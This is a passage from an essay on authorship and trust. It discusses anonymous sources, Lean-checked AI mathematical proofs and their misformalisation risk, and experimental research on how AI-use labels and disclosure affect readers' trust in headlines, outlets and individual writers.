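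A publication can vouch that an unnamed source exists without vouching for what the source says. In August 2026 The Economist published an article that questioned the economist Daron Acemoglu's place at the top of the profession. Maliranta (2026), in the Finnish editorial *Acemoglulla on asiaa*, points out that the article's harshest claims came from unnamed people, and asks how much weight a reader should give to what someone says and how much to who says it. Other economists can rerun a regression that an unnamed critic calls faulty, but a remark that Acemoglu's work is overrated depends on the critic's judgement, which a reader cannot assess without knowing the critic. An unsigned article that relies on such remarks puts the publication's reputation behind opinions that nobody has to defend.

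The Economist's anonymity is also under commercial pressure. Dudraj (2026), in *'The Economist', which doesn't even reveal the author's name*, reported in April that the newspaper was adding a video feature to its app, and it is hard to put journalists on screen without audiences getting to know them individually.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and their proofs. A formal proof breaks an argument into very small steps, each of which must follow by fixed rules from definitions, basic assumptions (axioms), or theorems already proved. A small program at the centre of Lean, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can download the files and repeat the check without using the AI that wrote them. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* concluded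 that nobody had to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics of its September 2026 result in fluid dynamics.

A writer can cheat in a Lean proof by marking a gap with a placeholder or by adding a convenient assumption as an extra axiom. Readers can easily spot either trick, because Lean can list everything that a finished proof assumes.

The harder job is to make sure the formal statement means what its author intended. The ternary Goldbach conjecture holds that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean with a faulty definition of "prime" that includes 1. The formal statement is then weaker than the conjecture, because it also allows sums such as 1 + 3 + 3. Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof of the weaker statement, and a headline announcing a proof of the conjecture would be wrong. A reader's comment below *The part of Navier-Stokes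 no one is talking about* (2026) points out that formal verification checks whether a proof establishes what someone wrote down, but not whether they wrote down the right thing.

People therefore still have to read the formal statements, though this is much less reading than before. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that one OpenAI release listed its twelve main formal statements, so anyone checking the translation could read those instead of 249 pages. Another paper, on the Riemann zeta function, which controls how prime numbers are spaced, runs to 199 pages, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that its formal statement takes nine lines. That statement also uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room to rig the statement.

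Someone still has to check that the formal statements match the original problems. OpenAI published that paper on 6 October with results on 371 other problems, and 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done this check. Projects in the field also rely on people for it. Lean's public leaderboard has people review each new problem, while software verifies the solutions. *Formal Conjectures*, an open collection of problems, asks contributors to report and repair "misformalisations".

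Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, and the conjecture holds that the sharpest focusing never lasts, so at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than at its peak. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension using a newly constructed auxiliary equation. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the company had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version a day later, and then put both on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

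Someone who wants to know whether the conjecture is true can run the check and read the formal statement. The statement has to define waves and ways of measuring their concentration, so it takes more expertise to read than a claim about whole numbers, but any specialist can read it and publish an objection. No one at OpenAI needs to understand the argument, and the reader doesn't have to rely on anyone's good character. This is the clearest case of a source that deserves belief without an author, and reliabilists can easily explain it.

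An author's name gives less assurance than a formal proof checked by computer. Thomas Hales wanted a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, to convince the world that he was right. Peter Scholze, a highly respected mathematician, wanted a formal proof to convince himself, according to a review of a book about the proof assistant Lean on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), which also mentions Hales. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that when the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers with named human authors.

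A correct proof can still leave mathematicians without an explanation of why the theorem holds. In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as shepherds and organise groups that would study the new results. The shepherds are there to supply the part of authorship that the kernel cannot, which is somebody to ask. (Who should sign such a proof is a separate matter.)

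### What can stand in for a name

A named author lets readers estimate how likely a claim is to be true, based on what they know about the person, and gives them someone to turn to if it is false. Other arrangements can do either job. A track record helps only with judging whether a claim is true. So does direct verification, but it works better than anything else because readers no longer need an estimate. An open record of changes lets readers see what was wrong and when it was corrected, even if they never learn who was at fault. An accountable institution is the only substitute that can also pay compensation.

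| Substitute | Wikipedia article | Economist article | Lean-checked proof | Private chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable institution | Weak: the foundation hosts, volunteers decide | Yes | Not needed for belief | A company exists but may disown the answer |
| Track record | For the site and for each account | Long, for the paper | Not needed for belief | For the model on average, in tests |
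| Open record of changes | Every edit | Published corrections | Often, in a public repository | None |
| Direct verification | Through citations | Sometimes | Yes, except for the meaning of the statement | Only if the answer contains something to check |

The chatbot does worst at keeping a public record of corrections. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a public repository with protocols for revising papers, and by 10 October the repository's history listed three withdrawn proofs and fourteen repaired ones. The company's chatbot answers have no such public history. If a later version of the model gives better advice about insulin, a user who acted on the earlier answer will not hear about it.

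The company could change this more easily than a newspaper could, because it often knows which accounts received an answer, while a newspaper does not know who read an article. If a chatbot company found that its model had been giving dangerous advice about insulin, it could write to those users and publish a notice of the fault. Searching private conversations intrudes on privacy, so a company might do it only for errors that can injure someone.

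Checking a chatbot's answer helps most when the user can test it directly, for example by running a program or opening a citation. Advice about the user's own insulin dose offers no such test. The user could compare it with a guideline, but someone who knew how to apply the guideline to their own case would have had little need for the chatbot.

### Anonymous people

If AI text is hard to trust because readers cannot find, question or assess whoever is behind it, then anonymous posts by people seem to have the same problem. The comparison holds for an unsigned page with no history, which is equally weak evidence whether a person or a model wrote it, and the reader usually cannot tell which did. This is a reason to trust a stray anonymous post as little as unchecked model output, not a reason to trust AI text more.

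Many anonymous sources still give readers some reason to trust them. A nurse who anonymously describes unsafe practice on her ward has seen the ward herself, can answer questions, and knows what she left out. If she posts under one pseudonym for years, readers can learn how often she has been right, and she has a reputation to protect. A court may also be able to make the website reveal her identity, so she could still be held legally responsible for what she writes.

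There are good reasons to protect writers who withhold their names. *Anonymity and Authority* calls anonymity "a mixed blessing" that lets people say worthwhile things they would not say under their own names. Its main example is the Federalist Papers, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published as "Publius" to argue for the American constitution. Readers could weigh the arguments for themselves, so it mattered little who wrote them. Wikipedia's editors have a more immediate reason to use pseudonyms. According to the public relations firm SEC Newgate UK, some have faced harassment, exposure of their private details, and threats from authoritarian governments. Requiring every text to bear its author's legal name would silence some of these people and would not stop a careless publisher from signing drafts unread.

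Accountability does not require such a rule either. A pseudonymous editor who answers questions on her discussion page and corrects her mistakes is identifiable enough for most readers, who want a reply and don't need her home address. But she cannot be expected to pay damages, which is one reason to want an institution to be responsible for claims that can injure people.

AI makes anonymous testimony harder to trust, because anyone can now generate a hundred false accounts of an unsafe hospital ward in an afternoon, and a real nurse's account looks like the rest. The Economist's treatment of the Russian official suggests a remedy. A newspaper, professional body or platform can privately confirm that a witness exists and was in a position to know, then publish the testimony without the name.

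## How AI labels and bylines change trust in information

A newspaper that vouches for an unnamed witness expects readers to believe an account more readily if they know who stands behind it. The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested that idea at Yale in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). Source credibility means how expert and honest an audience thinks a source is. Hovland and Weiss gave students short articles on four topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students saw an article attributed to a source that most of them trusted, and others saw the same text attributed to one that most of them doubted. The submarine article was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

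Immediately after reading, a net 23% of students had moved towards the view in an article from a trusted source, compared with about 7% for a doubted one. They learned the facts equally well from both. Four weeks later the gap had closed, because opinions had drifted back after articles from trusted sources and moved towards the article's view after those from doubted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that people remember an argument after they stop connecting it with its source. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded people of the source three weeks after they had heard a talk, and the gap reappeared. Later psychologists could reproduce the delayed rise in agreement with doubted sources, known as the sleeper effect, only under certain conditions.

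Experiments on AI labels use much the same design, showing people the same text with different notices about who or what wrote it. Most collect responses within minutes, so they would miss a change like the one Hovland and Weiss found. They also measure different things, and a reader can doubt a headline without thinking less of the newspaper, or trust a newspaper less and still read it more.

### Belief in a claim

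In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans judged 16 headlines that looked like Facebook posts and named no news outlet. Half were true, and ChatGPT had written half. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on AI headlines, and one of these groups also saw it on some human-written headlines. Another group saw only a "false" label, on every false headline.

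The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average, while the "false" label lowered them by 9.33 points. People did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". But the AI label's effect was about the same for true and false headlines, and for human and AI ones, so it did not help people tell good information from bad. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as more accurate than the human versions by 0.23 on a six-point scale. The label lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21, which removed nearly all of that advantage.

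The second experiment, with about 3,000 people, tested why the label had this effect. Altay and Gilardi told one group that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved the style. They told a second group that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. Participants who got no explanation reacted to the label much like those who believed AI had done everything. When participants learned that a journalist had written the article or supplied the sources, the label had no detectable effect. Readers therefore believe an article somewhat less when its AI label is unexplained because they assume that no person was involved.

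The Debrief, a science news site, reports an experiment in which disclosing AI use made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. If that held generally, labels would make readers worse at judging what is true. But the result conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that labels reduced the credibility of true and false headlines by similar amounts, and one surprising result is weak grounds for abandoning labels.

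Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with a background in machine learning the abstracts of published papers. Each abstract was the original, a version edited by a language model, or one the model had written from the rest of the paper. Half the participants knew which version they were reading, and the others had to guess. The guessers were right 35 times out of 98, hardly better than the one in three expected by chance.

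Knowing the origin raised trust in two of the three kinds of abstract. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in human-written abstracts was 0.38 among the guessers and 0.78 among those who knew. For AI-edited abstracts it was 0.28 and 0.83, and for fully AI-written ones 0.51 and 0.54. With so few participants, some of these differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that a label's effect depends on what readers assume without one. Altay and Gilardi's participants seem to have assumed that unlabelled headlines were human work. Specialists who suspect AI everywhere may be reassured to learn that a person wrote an abstract, or at least wrote the version that the model edited.

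### Trust in the outlet

A label can also change what readers think of the organisation that published a text. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed 1,483 Americans articles under the name of an invented news organisation, and told some of them that the organisation had used AI. A Californian start-up had generated the articles with AI, on the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit, and the criminal investigation of the American president's son.

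Readers who saw the AI label rated the organisation's trustworthiness 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who did not, a small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Both groups rated the article itself about equally accurate and fair. The drop in trust came mostly from people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. People who distrusted the news did not trust the organisation any more for using AI, although some publishers had hoped they would see AI as less biased than reporters.

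Toff and Simon also listed the news reports on which each article was based. With that list, the label did little harm to trust. Readers who can check an article against its sources have less need to trust the organisation, although the list may also have reassured people who never opened a link.

Later experiments changed the wording of the label. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes one by Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger, published in the journal *Journalism*. They showed 415 Americans a short fashion story from either Reuters or an unfamiliar marketing blog, with a label calling it AI-influenced, AI-assisted or AI-generated and a footnote explaining the terms. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the story's credibility at 5.03 when it was labeled AI-influenced, 4.41 when it was labeled AI-assisted and 3.85 when it was labeled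 AI-generated. The label made no significant difference to how credible they found the source, and they rated Reuters at 5.21 and the blog at 4.61.

These results look like the opposite of Toff and Simon's, where trust in the organisation fell but the article's rating did not change. The choice of outlet may explain part of the difference. Readers knew nothing about the invented organisation except that it used AI, but they already had a view of Reuters. The difference between "influenced" and "generated" is also several times larger than the effects in other experiments. The footnote mentioned all three terms, which made it easy for readers to compare them. Merle and colleagues also excluded participants who could not recall the label, which an ordinary reader may never notice. The study had no unlabelled group, so it could not show whether "AI-influenced" lowers a publisher's credibility.

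Careful wording may not stop AI labels from lowering trust. *Feeling iffy about generative AI* reports an experiment in which 683 people judged news that varied in several ways at once, including what journalists had used AI for. Every kind of AI use lowered trust, by an amount that depended on people's politics and on what they knew and thought about AI. This format presents even a minor use of AI as something to evaluate, which may explain why the experiment found a loss of trust for light editing when Altay and Gilardi did not.

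### Willingness to read

People are much less willing to read AI-written news in principle than these small drops in trust suggest. Toff and Simon cite a 2023 Swiss survey in which 29.1% of people said they would read news written entirely by AI, against 84.3% for news made without AI. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality (2024)* asked 599 Swiss participants to rate the quality of articles that were written by journalists, rewritten by AI or written entirely by AI. Their ratings did not explain whether they wanted to read AI-generated news.

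In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article on protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. The article came with either the original agency photograph or a close AI-generated copy. Some readers saw a credit naming the photographer or a label saying that AI had made the image, and others saw neither. The researchers then offered everyone The Conversation's weekly newsletter, to measure what readers chose to do rather than their opinions.

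| Image | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, photographer credited | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 37.2% | 51.6% |

None of the differences in newsletter requests was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to rule out average effects above roughly 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but a smaller effect is possible. Readers who saw the labelled AI image rated the outlet, The Conversation, slightly lower than those who saw the credited photograph. One participant concluded from the label under the picture that AI had written the whole article.

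Readers who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, even when they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief drives demand. But they did not assign beliefs at random, and they asked about the image after people had decided about the newsletter, so people who disliked the article might have been more likely to say its photograph was AI-generated. To address this, the researchers estimated the effect of belief using the randomly assigned label, which made more people think the image was AI-generated. That analysis supports the claim about outlet ratings, but its estimate for newsletter requests is too imprecise to show whether belief affects them.

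Nearly half the readers of the unaltered article thought a genuine photograph was AI-generated. A publisher that never uses AI can therefore still lose readers' trust because they think it does. Crediting the photographer changed the minds of only about one reader in 25.

### When readers expect fakes

Such suspicion could damage every news organisation, or it could make readers value the ones they trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected daily newspaper in Munich. In February and March 2025, the newspaper offered a quiz to its subscribers by email and to a small share of website visitors in a pop-up window. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers.

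The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two quizzes. One asked them to pick out AI-generated pictures from three pairs, and they got only 28% of the answers right. The other asked in which countries real pictures had been taken, and people got 88% right. Both took about four minutes, but only the AI quiz showed people how poor they were at spotting fakes.

People who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, with declines for the Süddeutsche, public broadcasters, the tabloid Bild and social media. Yet they visited the Süddeutsche's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days. Among about 6,000 people whose answers the researchers could match with subscription records, roughly 4% of the control group had cancelled after five months, compared with roughly 3% of the AI quiz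 group. Campante and colleagues estimate that this 1.1-point increase in retention would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

Their explanation is that a trusted outlet can lose trust and gain value at the same time. A reader might expect 1% of the pictures in her newspaper and 10% of those in her social media feed to be fake, then raise these figures to 2% and 30% after the quiz. She would trust the newspaper less, but choosing it over the feed would now protect her from far more fakes than before, so she would have more reason to pay for it.

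However, the quiz's warning about AI came from the newspaper itself, so readers may have stayed because they appreciated the warning or saw that the staff took fakes seriously. The extra visits came from people who already read the paper heavily, while light readers did not change their habits. A survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation. Subscribers may therefore have stayed for a reason other than lasting worry, such as a habit that began in the days after the quiz.

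The experiment also doesn't show which quality of the newspaper readers valued. The Süddeutsche has an identifiable publisher that can be sued and has to correct its mistakes. It has a long record too, and it helped break the Panama Papers story about offshore finance. Either its accountability or its record would give a worried reader a reason to stay. Giving the same quiz to readers of a little-known site with a responsible editor would help separate the two.

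### Persuasion

Policymakers often propose labels as a defence against AI-written propaganda. This defence works only if labels change how far a text moves people's opinions. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this in 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read an AI-generated message in favour of it, and rated it again. The researchers chose four policies on which few people held firm views: research into engineering the climate, importing prescription drugs, paying college athletes, and making social media platforms liable for content.

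Some participants read that an expert AI model trained in US policy had generated the message, others read that a policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author. About 95% of the AI group and 89% of the human group believed the label. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly affect the increase.

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (0 to 100 scale) | 95% confidence interval |
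|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |

The comparison with no label matters more for policy, because human work would usually go unlabelled under a labelling law. Even at the lower end of the interval, the AI label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. It also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Among older participants, however, the AI label made messages 3.13 points less persuasive than the human label did.

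Hovland and Weiss found a far larger effect because they compared sources their students thought highly of with sources they thought poorly of. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and human authors as experts, so a plain "AI-generated" label may have an effect that their study missed. Their messages also gave arguments and evidence that readers could judge for themselves, while Altay and Gilardi's participants saw little more than a headline. A label may matter most when readers have little else to judge by.

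The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand before anyone read them. The participants did not know this and could not tell from the label whether a message was sound. A false message that looked equally well supported might have persuaded them just as much. If so, readers would learn from a label on the insulin article how the website made it, but most would be just as likely to follow its advice.

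### Human involvement and human accountability

Readers seem to penalise an AI-assisted text less when they learn that a person was involved. This doesn't show whether they also care that someone is accountable for it. An anonymous contractor may check a text and then leave the company, and whoever is accountable for it may never have read it.

The experiment that came closest to raising both matters, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), was small. It had 40 participants, recruited around a research campus, and the analysis covered the 34 who had noticed the disclosures. Everyone first read four articles from one fictional news outlet without any disclosure. Over two more sessions, 16 people read articles with a one-line disclosure that AI had edited or largely generated the text. The other 18 saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that a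 journalist had reviewed the article, and gave an email address for reporting errors.

The long notice contained almost everything an advocate of accountable authorship would ask for except a name, but it did not increase trust. Participants rated the outlet about 9.9 out of 15 both with the long notice and with none. Ratings of the lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2. Half the participants would have subscribed after the session without notices, compared with 44% with the one-line notice and 28% with the long notice. When the long notice said that AI had written most of the article, four of the 18 would have subscribed.

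But the long notice differed from the short one in several ways. It told people more about the AI's role, and they may have disliked what they learned. It was also longer, and some participants compared it to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. The reassurance about human review and the address for reporting errors may have helped a little without making up for the rest. The session without notices always came first, so tiredness may have affected the comparison with it. With 18 participants, two or three people deciding differently would have noticeably changed the subscription figures.

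In interviews, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed notice. Some described the contact address as a step towards accountability, and people criticised the one-line notice for omitting it and the assurance that a human had approved the article. Readers can evidently want this information without trusting an outlet more for providing it. Two participants said that what mattered was who made the disclosure, because they trusted certain outlets and journalists to use AI responsibly.

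Real newsrooms have also tried longer notices. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes newsrooms that wrote their own notices for stories involving AI. They followed advice to explain how and why they had used AI and what human oversight they had kept. Each notice ended with an invitation to a survey, and the responses showed that disclosure both helped and hurt trust. The respondents had read to the end of a notice and chosen to answer, so they may not represent other readers. A journalist reviewed the material in every case, which was responsible but left no unreviewed stories for comparison.

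None of these experiments varied accountability while keeping everything else the same.

| Experiment | What readers learned about human work | What readers learned about who would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Varied from a journalist writing the article to no journalist at all | Nothing |
| Toff and Simon | Some learned that the organisation had used AI | The same invented organisation for everyone |
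| Merle and colleagues | Varied with the label | Reuters or a little-known blog, which also differ in reputation |
| Adena and colleagues | Some saw the photographer's name or an AI label | The Conversation for everyone |
| Gallegos and colleagues | A human expert, an expert AI model or no author | Nothing |
| Prajod and colleagues | Review by a journalist, in the long notice only | An email address for errors, in the same notice |

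The British experiment comes closest to testing a byline, because readers saw the same picture in the same article with and without the photographer's name. The name made no detectable difference to newsletter requests. It told readers who had taken the picture, but most of them probably relied on The Conversation to take responsibility for it.

After their experiment, Toff and Simon asked participants whether news organisations should tell readers when they use AI, or need not do so "as long as they stand by their reporting". More than 80% wanted to be told, and between 11% and 15% chose the other answer. Most participants therefore did not see a publisher's responsibility as a replacement for a label, although European law sometimes accepts it as one. Participants had to choose one answer, so the results do not show how many would have wanted both.

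The diet article could be used to test the effect of accountability by itself. Researchers could tell every reader that AI drafted the article and vary the rest of the notice across four groups. The first group would read nothing more. The second would read that a dietitian had checked the text, and the third that a named editor was responsible for it and would reply to questions and correct errors. The fourth would read both statements. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people per label to detect a three-point difference on their scale, so four groups would require about 2,000 people.

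The difficulty would be that readers draw conclusions from what a notice leaves out. Many would assume that an editor who puts her name to an article has checked it, and that a website that pays a dietitian will take responsibility for her advice. The researchers would have to ask participants what they had assumed, and repeat the named-editor test with a notice stating that nobody had checked the text. They would also need to test again a month later, when readers might remember the advice about insulin but not whose name was on it.

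## How disclosing AI use changes trust in the person who discloses

An editor who puts her name on an AI-drafted diet article also has to decide whether to tell readers that AI drafted it. Most experiments on labels measure belief in a headline or trust in a news outlet, but colleagues and readers may also trust the editor herself less once they know.

### The cost of disclosing

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Those disclosing included professors, managers, analysts and designers, and in some experiments organisations such as investment funds. According to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with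 grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Schilke and Reimann tested softer disclosures, stating that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output, and trust still fell. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when participants already knew that AI was involved. Those participants learned nothing new from the disclosure, so the act of disclosing seems to have caused some of the drop.

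Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Students expect a professor to read their essays, and a notice about AI draws attention to the departure from that expectation. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had sent a colleague a dismissal letter. Some participants saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 15%, or just under half a standard deviation. This is about three times the drop that Toff and Simon found for a news organisation.

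Participants who knew about the use of ChatGPT also rated the director's way of working as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice an unusual practice and then start to doubt the person's effort and sincerity. But they only measured these judgements and did not vary them experimentally, so the order remains a conjecture.

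Sincerity seems to matter. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues asked 261 Japanese participants to rate the author of a text, told them that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of it, and asked them to rate the author again. (AI had written all the texts.) Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell. They fell most for social and interpersonal writing, such as a letter of thanks or a letter to a friend in hospital.

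Some loss of trust may be reasonable. Readers who learn that an editor published an AI draft without reading it should rely on her less. In Prajod and colleagues' small newsroom experiment, participants checked sources more often when a notice disclosed AI use. The loss is harder to justify when an editor discloses using AI only to proofread, because a careful editor then loses trust along with a careless one. It is unclear how much each loses.

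### When somebody else reveals it

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. Long, Oyewole and colleagues measured both losses of trust on the same scale in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts were real and, as far as the researchers knew, made without AI.

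Some participants saw a notice that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a denial that AI was involved, and some saw neither. Another group read all four posts without a notice and then learned that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such posts and decided not to say so.

| What participants learned | Change in the CDC's trustworthiness (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| AI use, stated with each post | −0.01 |
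| AI use, revealed afterwards by news reports | −0.51 |

An upfront notice therefore barely reduced trust in the agency, but it made the posts less credible, by 0.18 on another seven-point scale. Calling the posts "edited" by AI was no better than calling them "generated". Readers who saw a notice also answered fewer questions about the posts correctly. Long and colleagues' model implies a 17% fall in the odds of a correct answer, which lowers the share of correct answers by only two or three percentage points, although they describe it as knowing 17% less.

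It is unclear why disclosing AI use reduced trust in the professors and designers in Schilke and Reimann's studies but not in the CDC. People's existing opinions of the CDC and Reuters may have protected both. Schilke and Reimann leave open whether their findings extend to established relationships.

### When concealment pays

Suppose that disclosure costs a person d in lost trust, that exposure would cost x, and that the probability of exposure is r. If she cares only about her reputation, concealment pays when

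r × x < d

or, equivalently, when r is less than d/x. With Long and colleagues' figures for trustworthiness, d/x is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. An agency in the CDC's position should disclose unless it is almost certain that nobody will find out.

That threshold is imprecise because d is close to zero. Within the margin of error, d could be as large as 0.17, which would raise the threshold to about a third. Disclosure could also increase trust slightly, in which case concealment would never be the better choice. The agency may also care whether people believe its posts. If it values a point of message credibility as much as a point of its own trustworthiness, d becomes 0.19 and the threshold becomes 37%.

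The calculation is very different for a stranger. A graphic designer might lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing, as in Schilke and Reimann's experiment. Suppose, using invented figures, that being exposed would lose her 30% and that each percentage point of trust is worth €100 in future work. Then she loses €2,000 by disclosing (d) and €3,000 if she is exposed (x), so concealment pays unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds.

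An employer, a client's contract or a law could impose a fine, F, when concealed AI use is discovered. If r is the chance of discovery, x the loss from being exposed and d the loss from disclosing, concealment leaves someone better off only when r × (x + F) < d. To make disclosure the better option, the fine must exceed d/r − x.

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of concealment without a fine | Fine needed to make disclosure cheaper |
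|---|---|---|
| 3% | €90 | Over €63,667 |
| 10% | €300 | Over €17,000 |
| 25% | €750 | Over €5,000 |
| 50% | €1,500 | Over €1,000 |
| 70% | €2,100 | None |

Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 50% reduces the necessary fine by more than nine-tenths. A mandate without enforcement can therefore do harm, because the honest designer still loses d while her competitors say nothing and keep their clients. Schilke and Reimann warn of this effect and suggest, in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), that employers enforce disclosure rules with AI detectors.

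Detectors would mostly catch careless users. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a finding that leading detectors flagged 97% of the literary prose a model wrote when simply prompted, but only 3% of the prose from a model fine-tuned on a particular author's work. A designer or novelist who fine-tuned a model in this way would be in the top row of the table. Detectors also sometimes flag work made without AI, which would wrongly expose people who had nothing to disclose.

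The chance of exposure grows with each job. If someone hides AI use on 50 jobs, each with an independent 2% chance of discovery, there is a 64% chance that at least one client finds out. One discovery may also lead other clients to ask about earlier work.

The calculation covers only the writer's or designer's reputation, not what she owes other people. A client who paid for a designer's own drawings has a separate complaint, because the designer promised to make them herself. Exposure then reveals a broken promise as well as the use of AI, which may partly explain why it harms her reputation so much more than disclosure does.

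### Suspicion without a label

Writers who say nothing about AI may still be suspected of using it. In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. According to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), suspicion of AI authorship reduced trust only when participants believed the set mixed human and AI profiles, not when they believed AI had written them all. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

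When a set of host profiles mixes human and AI writing, any profile might be AI-written, so a host who wrote every word can lose trust because other hosts use AI. People who conceal AI use therefore shift part of the loss of trust onto those who don't use it. An honest host cannot easily solve this by denying AI use, since a dishonest host can make the same denial. In Long and colleagues' experiment, posts stating that no AI was involved were not significantly more credible than posts that didn't mention AI. Participants seem not to have suspected AI when nobody mentioned it, so there was little suspicion for a denial to remove.

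Dibia looked for unprompted suspicion of AI authorship in Amazon reviews. He collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books, used a language model to identify those that accused the book of being AI-written, and checked a sample by hand. Only 4.4% of the reviews made this accusation. The share was below 6% in every category except books about generative AI, where it was 35.1%, though that was only 13 of 37 reviews.

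Some reviewers had good evidence, such as pictures of the wrong plants in a gardening guide whose author they could not trace. But of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, seven cited no evidence. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. "AI-generated" has partly become a way of calling a book shallow. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI or machine learning also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for gardening, history and self-help books.

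These accusations had no visible effect on a book's sales rank. Books that attracted them had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, against 7 for the others. One book kept an average of 4.1 stars although half of its most prominent critical reviews accused it of being AI-written. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so any books that suspicion had pushed off the lists would be missing. The accusations may also have had little effect because an accusation from an unknown reviewer proves little. Long and colleagues' participants read about news reports, which are a much stronger form of exposure, so the effect of exposure probably depends on who reveals the AI use and on what evidence.

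### What readers expect and what writers do

People are less likely to consider disclosure of AI use necessary when they imagine themselves as the writer rather than the reader. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 Americans a short description of someone writing with AI in a setting that did not forbid it. Some participants took the reader's position and others the writer's, and each said whether disclosure was necessary. The odds of saying yes were 79.7% lower for writers than for readers.

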